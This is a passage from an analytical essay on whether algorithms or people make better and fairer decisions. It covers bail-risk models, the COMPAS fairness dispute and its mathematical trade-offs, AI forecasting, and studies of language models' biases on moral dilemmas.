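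The lenient judges' 829 releases also allow a direct comparison of results. The second group of judges jailed 66 more people and cut missed court dates by 9.9%. Jailing the 66 people with the highest predicted risk among the 829 would have cut missed dates by 20.1%, and jailing only 28 of them would have matched the judges' 9.9%. This calculation doesn't require guessing how jailed people would have behaved if released, because it only jails people who were released and whose behaviour the court recorded.

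The comparison assumes that lenient judges have no special talent for spotting, say from a defendant's manner, who will return to court. If they had one, the people they released would be more likely to return than their files suggest. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model only on people released by lenient judges and used it to predict the behaviour of people released by stricter judges. The predictions fitted well, which is good evidence against such a talent.

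The headline figures come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the model decides every case. According to the published paper, the model could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% while jailing defendants at the same rate as the judges, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more missed dates. Because the model would release some people whom the judges jailed, the team had to guess how they would have behaved, and assumed they would have acted like similar defendants who went free. Even if everyone the most lenient judges would have jailed were certain to miss court, the model would still have cut missed dates by about 14% or jailing by about 19%. The team also assumed that judges would always follow the model. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines what happens when they don't, which is covered in the discussion of human reviewers.

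Kleinberg and colleagues also repeated the old experiment of copying the judge. They trained a second model to predict whether a judge would release a defendant, and used its predictions to choose who else to jail. This achieved roughly half of the first model's gain, though the second model was not trained on who missed court. Models of individual judges also did better than the judges themselves, so the gain did not come only from averaging many people's opinions. Judges see things that no file records, such as how a defendant dresses or meets their eye. On the whole, ignoring these details made the predictions better. It should have made them worse if the details were mostly broken legs, meaning facts that justify overriding a model.

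### What the judges may have wanted

Judges who do worse than a model at predicting missed court dates may be trying to prevent something else. Some New York judges may have worried more about violence, even though state law directed them to focus on missed court dates. The team therefore counted arrests for murder, rape and robbery. A model trained only on missed court dates would also have reduced these arrests by 13.3%, and a model trained directly on the arrests would have reduced them by 57.3%.

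Judges may also have wanted to avoid widening racial gaps. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 88.9% of the defendants the judges jailed and 90.1% of those the model jailed. When the team capped the number of black and Hispanic defendants the model could jail at the judges' figures, the model kept nearly all of its advantage. This result does not establish whether such a cap is the right notion of fairness.

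Other aims are harder to check, because the files recorded neither jobs nor families. A judge who releases a risky defendant so that the defendant's daughter keeps her father looks like a poor predictor in the data. Kleinberg and colleagues cite indirect evidence from a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which judges who received risk-based guidelines changed their decisions to fit them. They argue that judges who were already pursuing their own aims well would have ignored the guidelines. This evidence is weak, because people also follow guidelines out of deference or to avoid blame. Missed court dates are also a crude measure, because they include both people who forgot the date and people who fled the state.

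The team cautions against applying the result too broadly. Sentencing resembles bail in that a judge may want to know whether an offender will reoffend, but it also depends on deterrence, retribution and remorse, which nobody measures. They say it would be foolish to claim that a model improves sentencing merely because it predicts reoffending better. The same caution applies to most of society's largest decisions.

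### COMPAS against untrained people

Judges are not the only people to whom one can compare a model. COMPAS is a commercial risk score, and according to *Psychological AI* American courts have consulted it for more than a million defendants. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested it against people they had recruited online and paid a few dollars. Each read short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County in Florida, giving their age, sex, charge and criminal record, and said whether each would be arrested again within two years. The typical participant was right about 64% of the time. When groups of 20 voted, they were right 67% of the time, and COMPAS was right about 65% of the time. (Whether COMPAS treats black and white defendants fairly comes up in the next section.)

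Dressel and Farid also found that a model using only age and the number of previous convictions did as well as COMPAS, which draws on 137 items. Dawes would have expected this result. *Psychological AI* goes further and recommends a method that selects a few features, fits their weights and then rounds them. A court could print such a rule on a card so that a defendant could check the sum.

The result for untrained people depended on the set-up. Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and Jennifer Skeem repeated the experiment in 2020 and got nearly the same result under the original conditions. But under those conditions, participants were told after every answer whether they had been right, which teaches them the base rate, or how common an outcome is within a group. When Lin and colleagues removed the feedback, people fell further behind the algorithms. The algorithms also predicted better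 than people when both were given more detailed information about each defendant, because the algorithms could make better use of it.

Courtrooms are closer to the second experiment, because a judge may learn months later, if at all, that someone she released missed a court date, and she never learns how the people she jailed would have behaved if released. Lin and colleagues' results are therefore the better guide to what a court loses by not using a model. Dressel and Farid's results give good reason to doubt that a court needs an expensive and secret one.

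All of these figures measure what the police and courts record rather than crime itself. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, more of its residents will appear to reoffend. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* (2025) describes models trained on convictions instead of arrests, so that a wrongful arrest does not count as a new offence. However, these models miss every crime that never leads to a conviction.

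### When nobody predicts well

A model can predict better than people without being very accurate. The New York bail model scored 0.707 on a common measure of accuracy, which means that when comparing a random defendant who missed court with a random one who didn't, it gives the first a higher risk about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

A large contest suggested that more data and more advanced methods may not improve predictions much. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues ran the Fragile Families Challenge and reported the results in 2020. They used a study that had followed thousands of American children since birth, many with unmarried parents. Competing teams received nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years up to the child's ninth birthday, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15. These included the child's school grades, whether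 the family had been evicted and whether the parent had lost a job. The organisers gave the teams the true outcomes for half of the families to train their models, and kept back the rest to test the predictions.

They judged the 160 teams by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error of guessing the average for everyone)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average has an R² of 0. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.05, a model's squared error is still 95% of what it would be from predicting the average for every family. A simple regression with four variables did almost as well as the winners.

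The contest did not compare the models with people, so it is no evidence that a social worker would have done better. It does bear on premise 2. Machines can handle far more data, as that premise claims, but the extra data may contain little about what will happen. Someone may lose a job because an employer goes bankrupt, which nobody could foresee from a survey of a nine-year-old's family. When a model leaves this much uncertain, an agency that treats a high score as a fact about a family will be wrong about many families. Using the score competently includes knowing how little it predicts.

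### Forecasting world events

All these models needed records of many similar cases, and nobody has such records for whether a particular ceasefire will hold. People who forecast events of this kind compete in tournaments, where they state probabilities. Organisers often grade them by the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of those probabilities, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

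Language models can compete in forecasting contests because they can read the news. A typical system searches for articles on the question, has a model estimate a probability from them several times and averages the results. In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that such a system scored 0.179, while the pooled forecasts of people on forecasting websites scored 0.149 (lower is better). ForecastBench, a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses only questions whose answers nobody yet knows, so models cannot have learned them in training. In October 2025 the institute reported that the best language model on the test scored 0.101, while superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081.

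The gap has since closed in at least one public contest. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a seasonal cup on current events, and a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the summer of 2025. In September 2026 the Hindustan Times reported that an AI had won a seasonal cup (*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). One win is limited evidence, because a season has few questions and an entrant can come first by making several confident forecasts that happen to be right. It is also easier to beat each person separately than to beat their pooled forecast, because pooling cancels much of their random error. Still, we can no longer safely assume that machines predict well only where there are records of thousands of similar cases.

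That weakens one reason for keeping war and foreign policy with people, which is that every crisis is new. A cabinet could now ask a machine how likely a neighbour is to invade by June, or how many soldiers would probably die repelling the invasion, and Metaculus could score the answers the following summer. But events by then would not show whether defending the territory was worth those deaths, so nobody could score an answer to that question.

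## Can machines supply the facts while people decide what is fair?

If machines predict well but nobody can score an answer about values, one option is to let machines supply the facts and leave the values to people. In *How to Define the Enduring Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) distinguishes "fact-based" from "judgment-based" decisions. He argues that patients would want a machine to read their cancer test if it did so better than a doctor, because whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact. He treats a country's choice of immigration policy as a question of judgement, along with how to weigh one neighbour's right to play music against another's right to quiet. He suggests that once people had agreed on rules for such matters, machines could perhaps apply them and send the hard cases back to people.

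Schneier uses chess to show where fact-based work is heading. For a time, a good player with a good computer could beat either one alone, but now the best computer wins without help. Chess suits his argument because both players agree on what counts as winning. People have no such agreement about immigration, so nobody can show in the same way that one policy is better than another.

Most decisions involve both facts and values, however. A reader of the blog version of Schneier's essay, *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025), pointed out that driverless cars might kill fewer people than human drivers do, and a society might still find those deaths less acceptable. In the cancer example, a scan gives a probability of cancer, but a hospital has to choose how high that probability must be before a surgeon operates. That choice depends on how many needless operations one early cure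 is worth, so the machine can make only part of the decision.

Another reader pointed out that people once thought only humans could play chess at grandmaster level, and asked what should happen when someone claims that a system is better at an ethical question too. Schneier predicts that value judgements "will likely remain our domain", but that prediction gives no reason why they should.

### Robbins's case against machine evaluation

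The philosopher Scott Robbins argues in *What machines shouldn't do* (2025) that people should not delegate evaluations to machines at all, and that they should settle this before asking how to keep control of a machine. *Meaningful human control over opaque machines* (Robbins, 2020) sorts the outputs of a camera system into three kinds. "Man" and "black bag" are descriptive. "Bad" is a thin evaluative term, which gives a verdict and almost no description. "Suspicious" is a thick evaluative term, which gives both. It might describe someone who is alone, wearing a ski mask and biting his fingernails, and it also implies that something is wrong with him. Robbins would let the machine report that a man is "solitary" and "loitering", and leave a person to decide whether he is suspicious.

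One of Robbins's reasons is that nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates. A court can check whether a defendant returned to court, but there may be no later event that shows whether a man deserved to be called "suspicious". This is a good reason for caution, but not for preferring a police officer's judgement to a machine's, because the same problem applies to the officer. Robbins also holds that machines lack the moral agency needed for evaluation, which matters most in deciding who is accountable for a decision.

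His worry about people's values is harder to dismiss. Officers who work for years with a camera that flags teenagers in hoods may come to find hoods suspicious. Human colleagues also influence an officer's values, but they disagree with one another and the officer can argue with them. A single system, by contrast, could spread the same suspicion through every police force that bought it.

Robbins's remaining reason is that we assess an evaluation by the considerations behind it, and that contemporary AI cannot provide these considerations. Language models now give reasons when asked, but those reasons are not necessarily what produced the answer. Robbins (2021), in *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*, adds that demanding explanations from a machine would help little, because people who already know what justifies a decision do not need the machine. He is only partly right, because a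 formula can still help people who know which considerations matter but combine them badly, as the doctors in the Hodgkin's disease study did.

The main difficulty is telling a description from an evaluation. "Loitering", Robbins's example of a safe description, usually means hanging around without a good reason. A man standing at a bus stop is waiting, but if he stands outside a jeweller's, someone may call it loitering. A machine that chooses between the two words judges whether he has a good reason to be there.

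### The dispute over COMPAS

A prediction that the police will arrest someone again looks like a safer case, because the arrest either happens or doesn't. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS, the risk score discussed in the last section, on defendants in Broward County. COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 and labels scores up to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters combined medium and high into one category of higher risk, and for most of the analysis they counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They found:

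| Rating and outcome | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against black defendants.

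The developer, Northpointe, which later became equivant, rejected this conclusion. The company's *Response to ProPublica* objects that ProPublica's statistics ignore the two groups' different base rates of reoffending. Northpointe instead compared how often defendants with the same rating reoffended. Among those rated higher risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants did, so a judge could interpret the rating in nearly the same way for both groups.

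Correcting a mistake in ProPublica's data doesn't resolve the disagreement over COMPAS. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the two-year dataset included too many reoffenders. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the calculated rate for people with a given rating. It has little effect on the error rates that ProPublica emphasised, because extra reoffenders don't change the share of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS rated as higher risk.

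The two sides were using different fairness criteria. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines four of them, each of which requires something to be equal between groups:

- Calibration: people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, whichever group they belong to.
- Predictive parity: people above the cutoff for higher risk reoffend at the same rate in each group.
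- Error rate balance: the groups have the same false positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders whom the score puts above the cutoff) and the same false negative rate (the share of reoffenders whom it puts below).
- Statistical parity: the score puts the same share of each group above the cutoff.

A score can be calibrated without meeting predictive parity. If most higher-risk people in one group score 9 or 10, and most of those in the other score 5, the higher-risk people in the first group will reoffend more often, even though each score corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups. Chouldechova found that COMPAS was roughly calibrated and met predictive parity at the usual cutoffs, but its error rates differed between black and white defendants. On ProPublica's figures it also failed statistical parity, since it rated 59% of black defendants and 35% of white defendants as higher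 risk. Chouldechova sets statistical parity aside because it is hard to justify for predicting reoffending, though it may suit hiring or university admissions.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) gives moral arguments for both calibration and error rate balance. If scores are not calibrated, a 7 might mean a 60% risk for white defendants and a 40% risk for black ones, which would give a judge a reason to consider race when reading the score. If error rates are not balanced, people who were never going to reoffend get worse scores in one group than in the other, though they have done nothing to deserve them.

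### Why the criteria conflict

Northpointe could not have satisfied both sides by improving the formula a little. To see why, take a group of N people and call its base rate p, so that pN of them reoffend. The score puts all of these above the cutoff except the share it misses, which is the false negative rate (FNR). The number it catches is therefore

true positives = pN × (1 − FNR)

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people above the cutoff who do reoffend, which is the quantity that predictive parity makes equal. If the PPV is 0.7, there are 0.3 false positives for every 0.7 true ones. In general,

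false positives = true positives × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of false positives divided by the number of people who do not reoffend, (1 − p)N. Putting these together gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, the last two factors are equal and the first is not, so their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, the PPV is 0.7 and the FNR is 0.3:

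| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders above the cutoff (70% of them) | 350 | 140 |
| Everyone above the cutoff | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders above the cutoff | 150 | 60 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

In both groups, the rating is equally trustworthy and catches the same share of reoffenders. But people who would not have reoffended are four times as likely to get a higher-risk rating in the first group as in the second. The first group has more people above the cutoff, and therefore more mistaken higher-risk ratings, but fewer non-reoffenders, so a larger share of them are rated wrongly.

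In ProPublica's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS's higher-risk ratings had been correct equally often for both groups, and it had missed the same share of reoffenders in each, this difference alone would have made the false positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders rated higher-risk) about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also rated a larger share of black reoffenders higher-risk (72%, against 52% of white reoffenders). Differences in criminal records do not fully explain the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for black defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

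Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a more general version that needs no cutoff. They required that the score be calibrated, that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. Even with equal base rates, a score may still fail some of the conditions. Giving everybody the average risk would meet them all in that case, but it would give a judge no information about the person in court. Courts can't avoid the problem by accepting a score that only comes close to meeting all three, because that requires almost perfect prediction or almost equal base rates, and the New York bail model's predictions were far from perfect.

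### What a court has to choose

Chouldechova describes three options, each with a drawback. One is to keep predictive parity and equalise the false positive rates by letting the false negative rates differ. In Broward County, this would have meant raising the false negative rate for black defendants from 28% to around 70%. The score would then have missed most of the black defendants who went on to reoffend, and their victims would have suffered for it. Another option is to equalise the false negative rates and let the false positive rates differ, which would still expose a larger share of harmless people to jail in one group than in the other.

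Or it could give up predictive parity and balance both error rates, for example by setting a higher cutoff for black defendants than for white ones. Chouldechova thinks this may sometimes be the best choice, and calculates that allowing even a small difference in PPV leaves much more room to bring the error rates together. But with separate cutoffs, two defendants with the same score could receive different ratings because of their race. Some people would call that correcting an injustice and others racial discrimination, and more data about reoffending would not settle who is right.

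The best choice also depends on what the court does with the score. If a high score means jail, a false positive harms the defendant. But some agencies use scores to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble, and then a false negative harms the person who misses out on that help. If COMPAS scores had been used this way, the same error rates would have put white reoffenders at a disadvantage, because COMPAS rated nearly half of them as low risk.

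Even a court with only one group of defendants has to choose a cutoff. Suppose that releasing someone who reoffends is k times as bad as jailing someone who would not have reoffended. Releasing a person whose risk is r has an expected cost of r × k, and jailing them has an expected cost of 1 − r. Jail is the less costly option when

r > 1/(1 + k)

Chouldechova cites estimates of k, the harm of releasing someone who goes on to offend relative to the harm of jailing someone who would not have, from 2.6 to more than 15. At 2.6, the court should jail anyone with a risk above 28%, and at 15 anyone above about 6%. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Applied to bail, his ratio makes k one tenth and puts the cutoff at 91%. Three people who each used one of these values could therefore agree that a defendant's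 risk is 40%, yet two would jail him and the one using Blackstone's ratio would release him.

This is why the labels on a score matter. "Four in ten people with this score were arrested again within two years" is a description, whereas "high risk" is closer to Robbins's thick terms because it also implies that the chance is high enough to worry about. A company that prints that label has answered part of the judge's question, so a judge who wants only facts should ask for the percentage.

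### Choosing what to predict

Somebody also has to decide which fact a model should predict. In 2019 the health researcher Ziad Obermeyer and his colleagues examined a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It was supposed to find the people with the greatest medical needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost, because insurers keep good records of costs. The health system spent less on black patients than on equally ill white ones, partly because black patients had less access to care, so black patients had to be sicker than white patients to receive the same score.

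Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program predicted costs about equally well for both races, so it would have passed a calibration test that used cost as the outcome. Its designers mistakenly treated spending as a measure of illness, and more accurate cost predictions would not have fixed that.

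Court models have a similar weakness because they measure recorded crime. Chouldechova cites figures from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) showing that American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If 40% of each of two groups reoffend, but police catch three quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other, the recorded base rates will be 30% and 20%. The conflict between the criteria will then appear in the records even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. Nobody can tell from arrest records alone how much of the gap in Broward County arose this way.

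Choosing the outcome to predict, the cutoff and the fairness criterion involves value judgements, so the work cannot be divided simply into a machine reporting facts and a judge adding values afterwards. People can still make all of these choices, but in practice a software company may make them before any judge sees the score.

### Trade-offs people make without seeing them

People have no advantage over machines here. The proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan covers any way of assigning risks to people, including, as they point out, human judgement. A judge who estimates risk in her head also has to violate at least one of the criteria when base rates differ and she cannot predict perfectly. The difference is that she and the defendant probably don't know which one.

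Kleinberg, Mullainathan, Jens Ludwig and Cass Sunstein used this to defend algorithms in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). They argued that building a model forces its designers to specify what it should predict and from which data, and that outsiders can then examine those choices if the law gives them access. A person's reasons are much harder to examine. Kline and colleagues had to send employers more than 83,000 fictitious applications to measure racial bias in hiring. An auditor can test a model by entering the same file twice, changing only the name, and comparing the results. The New York bail researchers could also impose a racial cap on their model and see at once how this affected missed court dates, whereas nobody can rerun a judge's past decisions with a different idea of fairness.

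The argument that a model is easier to inspect than a judge depends on access to the model, which defendants often lack. Northpointe told ProPublica's reporters some of the factors behind its scores, such as education and whether a defendant had a job, but kept the calculations secret as proprietary. The reporters could measure the error rates only after obtaining the scores through a public records request and matching them to about 80,000 criminal records. A defendant challenging his own score cannot be expected to do that. Courts that want to make this argument should refuse to use a model whose formula is secret.

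Being able to change a model also has a drawback. One correction improves every later decision, which no training course for judges could do, but a mistake affects every decision too. When judges disagree, some defendants at least have a chance of escaping one judge's error.

### Do people share one idea of fairness?

People disagree about which fairness criterion to use, which makes it harder to leave the choice to them. In 2019 Megha Srivastava, Hoda Heidari and Andreas Krause showed people pairs of algorithms that made different errors, and worked out which criterion best matched each person's choices. Statistical parity matched best for predicting both crime and skin cancer. Chouldechova had found that criterion hard to justify for predicting reoffending, and neither ProPublica nor Northpointe had relied on it.

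In the same year, Nripsuta Saxena and colleagues asked people how to divide money between two loan applicants with different records of repayment. Participants tended to prefer dividing it in proportion to the repayment rates, which gives the better borrower more. The two studies offered different options, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but they give little support to the idea that people apply the same formula for fairness in every case.

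A 1984 experiment by Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel suggests why. They asked people to divide grapefruits and avocados between two men. When the men needed the fruit for a vitamin that their bodies extracted at different rates, most people chose the division that gave both men the same amount of the vitamin. When the same numbers described how much each man enjoyed the fruit, far fewer chose that division. These answers can be consistent, since one can sensibly hold that people's needs give them a stronger claim on others than their tastes do.

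It is more plausible that people know several standards of fairness, and can argue about which one a case calls for, than that they know a single correct one. If grasping fairness meant knowing a single correct standard, these results would count against premise 3, the claim that people grasp fairness and machines do not. Thoughtful people will still disagree about bail, but a court can adopt only one policy, so someone needs legitimate authority to choose it.

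### Language models and protected attributes

Language models make this division of labour harder to keep, because users can ask them directly who deserves help. In *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026) put such questions to nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In two of the four dilemmas, the choice was whom to protect, when a driver on a snowy night has room for one passenger or a fisherman can take one swimmer into his boat. In the other two, the choice was whom to harm, by throwing someone out of a sinking balloon or steering a car with failed brakes into one of three people.

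The prompts described the people only by characteristics such as age, race, gender, looks, clothing or disability. Many of these are protected attributes, meaning the law forbids discrimination based on them. The researchers used 7 single characteristics and 21 pairs. They asked each question 10 times in each of 5 rounds, across 4 dilemmas and 9 models, for a total of 50,400 trials.

All the models showed preferences. Overall, they favoured people the prompt called "modest", "black", "good-looking" or "disabled", and disfavoured those it called "luxury", "yellow" or "unpleasant-looking". Models that anyone can download leaned more towards African, disabled and androgynous people, while commercial models leaned more towards good-looking and masculine people in the harmful dilemmas. The models sometimes declined to choose by the listed characteristic, most often when it was gender, colour or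 race. Their choices also changed with the story. They mostly chose the 70-year-old to throw out of the balloon but the 8-year-old to hit with the car.

Some of the apparent prejudice in these results may be a tendency to choose the first or last option, if the prompts always gave the options in the order shown in the study's list of characteristics. In that list, "modest", "black" and "good-looking" each come first in their category, "luxury", "yellow" and "unpleasant-looking" come last, and the 8-year-old and the 70-year-old are at opposite ends of theirs. Xu and colleagues note that they did not vary their prompts. Order would not explain everything, since "disabled" comes second of two, but a repeat of the study should shuffle the options.

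The study also had no human comparison group, so it cannot show that people would choose more fairly. Developers have since released newer models that may behave differently. Still, even a habit of choosing by position would be a serious fault in a system that decides whom to rescue, because the order of a list is no better a reason than someone's looks. A legislature can at least set and publish the cutoff for a risk score. But a court that asked one of these models whom to release could be applying preferences that no legislature had chosen and that might change with the wording of the question.

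## How do language models compare with people on moral questions?

Xu and colleagues tested only models. Other researchers have compared models with people, using different measures. Some ask readers whose moral advice they prefer, some check whether a model gives the same answer when a question changes only in form, and others measure how closely a model's answers match people's.

A model could do well on all of these tests and still be wrong. Suppose a judge asks a model whether the burglar should wait for his trial in jail, and its answer is yes. Readers may admire its explanation, other judges may agree, and its answer may stay the same however the judge phrases the question. Jailing the man could still be unjust, and nobody has an answer key to settle it. Consistency tests can at least expose some mistakes without an answer key. If a model gives opposite answers to two phrasings of the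 question, one must be wrong, even if nobody knows which.

### Whose advice do readers prefer?

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong. In one case, a man holds a passer-by at gunpoint to get money for drugs. A philosophy undergraduate had written one passage in each pair, and GPT-4, a model from 2023, had written the other. Without knowing that a computer was involved, participants rated GPT-4's passages higher on almost every quality, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness.

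To give the students a fair chance, the researchers collected answers from 68 of them, used only the best, and told GPT-4 to keep its answers short. GPT-4's answers still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students'. When the researchers then told them that a computer had written one passage in each pair, participants identified it more often than they would have by chance. The researchers suggest that participants may have recognised it by its higher quality.

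All ten acts in the study broke either a moral rule or a social convention, so participants were mostly comparing explanations for verdicts they already agreed with. Clear writing has an advantage in that comparison, and the results don't show how well GPT-4 would answer a question on which thoughtful people disagree.

In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice on difficult moral questions from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with advice from the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. They also preferred GPT models' moral explanations to those of ordinary Americans. Maximilian Maier, a psychologist quoted in Dolan's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (2025), warns that such ratings do not make the advice any sounder. People usually ask for moral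 advice because they are unsure of the answer, so they are poor judges of whether the advice is correct.

Readers' ratings of an answer can also depend on who they think wrote it. In *A moral Turing test*, which used older GPT-3.5 models, readers agreed more with an answer when they believed a person had written it.

### Answering "no" to both questions

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested the consistency of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, all released by the end of 2024, and compared them with people. The first study gave 22 dilemmas to the models and to 285 people chosen to represent the American population. Nine were collective action problems, such as whether to save water in a drought, in which self-interest conflicts with the common good. The other 13 set the greater good against a moral rule, such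 as whether to help a patient die.

In the collective action problems, the models gave more altruistic answers than people. In the other dilemmas, their answers showed a stronger omission bias than people's and usually endorsed doing nothing.

A tendency to say "no" can look like a reluctance to act if every question asks whether to act. The second study, with 474 people, therefore worded each dilemma in different but logically equivalent ways. The omission bias remained, and the models also showed a bias towards answering "no" that people did not share. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a roommate who needs help while you are on an important call. A model may answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help, and when asked whether to stay on the call and not help.

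Suppose a model says "yes" 30% of the time when asked whether it would leave a call to help, and "yes" 40% of the time when asked whether it would stay on the call. Its answers to the first question imply that it would help in 30% of cases, while its answers to the second imply 60%, a difference of 30 percentage points that comes entirely from the wording.

The third study, with 491 people, used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. Both biases appeared again. Rewording a question from "yes" to "no" changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. The experiments on philosophers showed that framing affects people too, but in this study it affected them considerably less than the models.

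On questions about helping others, figures reported by 404 Media also make it hard to separate the models' greater altruism from their preference for inaction. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to do something. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were, for example by staying in a job that helps many people.

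In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues tested whether the biases came from fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. They compared three versions of Llama 3.1. These were the original text predictor, the version fine-tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot had strong omission and yes-no biases. Since the three versions share a starting point, this is good evidence that chatbot training caused the biases in Llama. It is weaker evidence about other companies' models, because the team did not compare versions of those from before chatbot training. Maier told Dolan that the biases came, paradoxically, from efforts to make models behave as companies and users thought a good chatbot should.

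### What the word "no" was hiding

A model that answers "no" to both questions might be biased against approving of anything, against the word "yes", or against whichever answer is listed first. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these explanations in 1.35 million trials on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models from 2025 and 2026. The questions came from 20 established dilemmas, and most models answered at several reasoning-effort settings.

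In each dilemma, one course of action serves the greater good and the other follows a moral rule. Let p₊ be how often a model endorses the first course when doing so means answering "yes", and p₋ how often it does so when that means answering "no". Then

lean = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull = p₊ − p₋

The lean estimates what the model favours once the effect of the answer word cancels out, and the pull measures that effect. In the earlier example, if the course in question is leaving the call, the model has a p₊ of 0.3 and a p₋ of 0.6. Its lean is −0.1, slightly against helping, and its pull is −0.3, towards "no".

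Huang also varied which answer came first. With "yes" printed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of −0.91, the largest in the study, which means that it endorsed a course 91 percentage points less often when that required a "yes". With "no" printed first, the published figures imply a pull of −0.49. The average of the two, −0.70, is the effect of the word, and half the difference between them, −0.21, is the effect of position. (Huang could not decode all of this model's replies, so the exact sizes are less certain than the direction.)

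To test whether the model was also reluctant to approve, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and alternated which label meant yes. Sonnet 4.5 then showed no clear preference for either verdict, so its apparent reluctance had come from the wording and position of the answer options.

Several newer models had the opposite problem. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a pull of only −0.08 in the ordinary yes-no test, which was not clearly different from zero and would have ranked it among the best models in the study. With neutral labels, however, it was 42 points more likely to endorse a course of action when that meant affirming the question than when it meant denying it. It would tend to agree both that it approved of a plan and that it opposed the plan. The ordinary test did not show this, presumably because the pull towards affirming and a pull away from the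 word "yes" cancelled out.

Asking a model to reason reduced its apparent bias in some cases. When Sonnet 4.5 reasoned at length, its apparent bias shrank by 0.70, and at maximum reasoning Claude Opus 5's biases were all small. Luna's preference for affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22. But a model may not reason even when told to. At the low setting, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning in 99.1% of trials.

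Huang's results change the explanation of the yes-no bias, but newer models still show this inconsistency in various forms. All ten models were finished chatbots, yet their biases pointed in different directions, so if fine-tuning is the cause, its effect must depend on how each company does the fine-tuning. Huang's tests do not overturn the finding of omission bias, because Huang classified each option by whether it served the greater good, not by whether it required action.

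### Hard cases are the sensitive ones

The biases mattered most where a model had no strong view. Huang measured each model's view separately by asking it to rate both courses on numerical scales, and then described its choices with the formula

p± = σ((θ ± m) / s)

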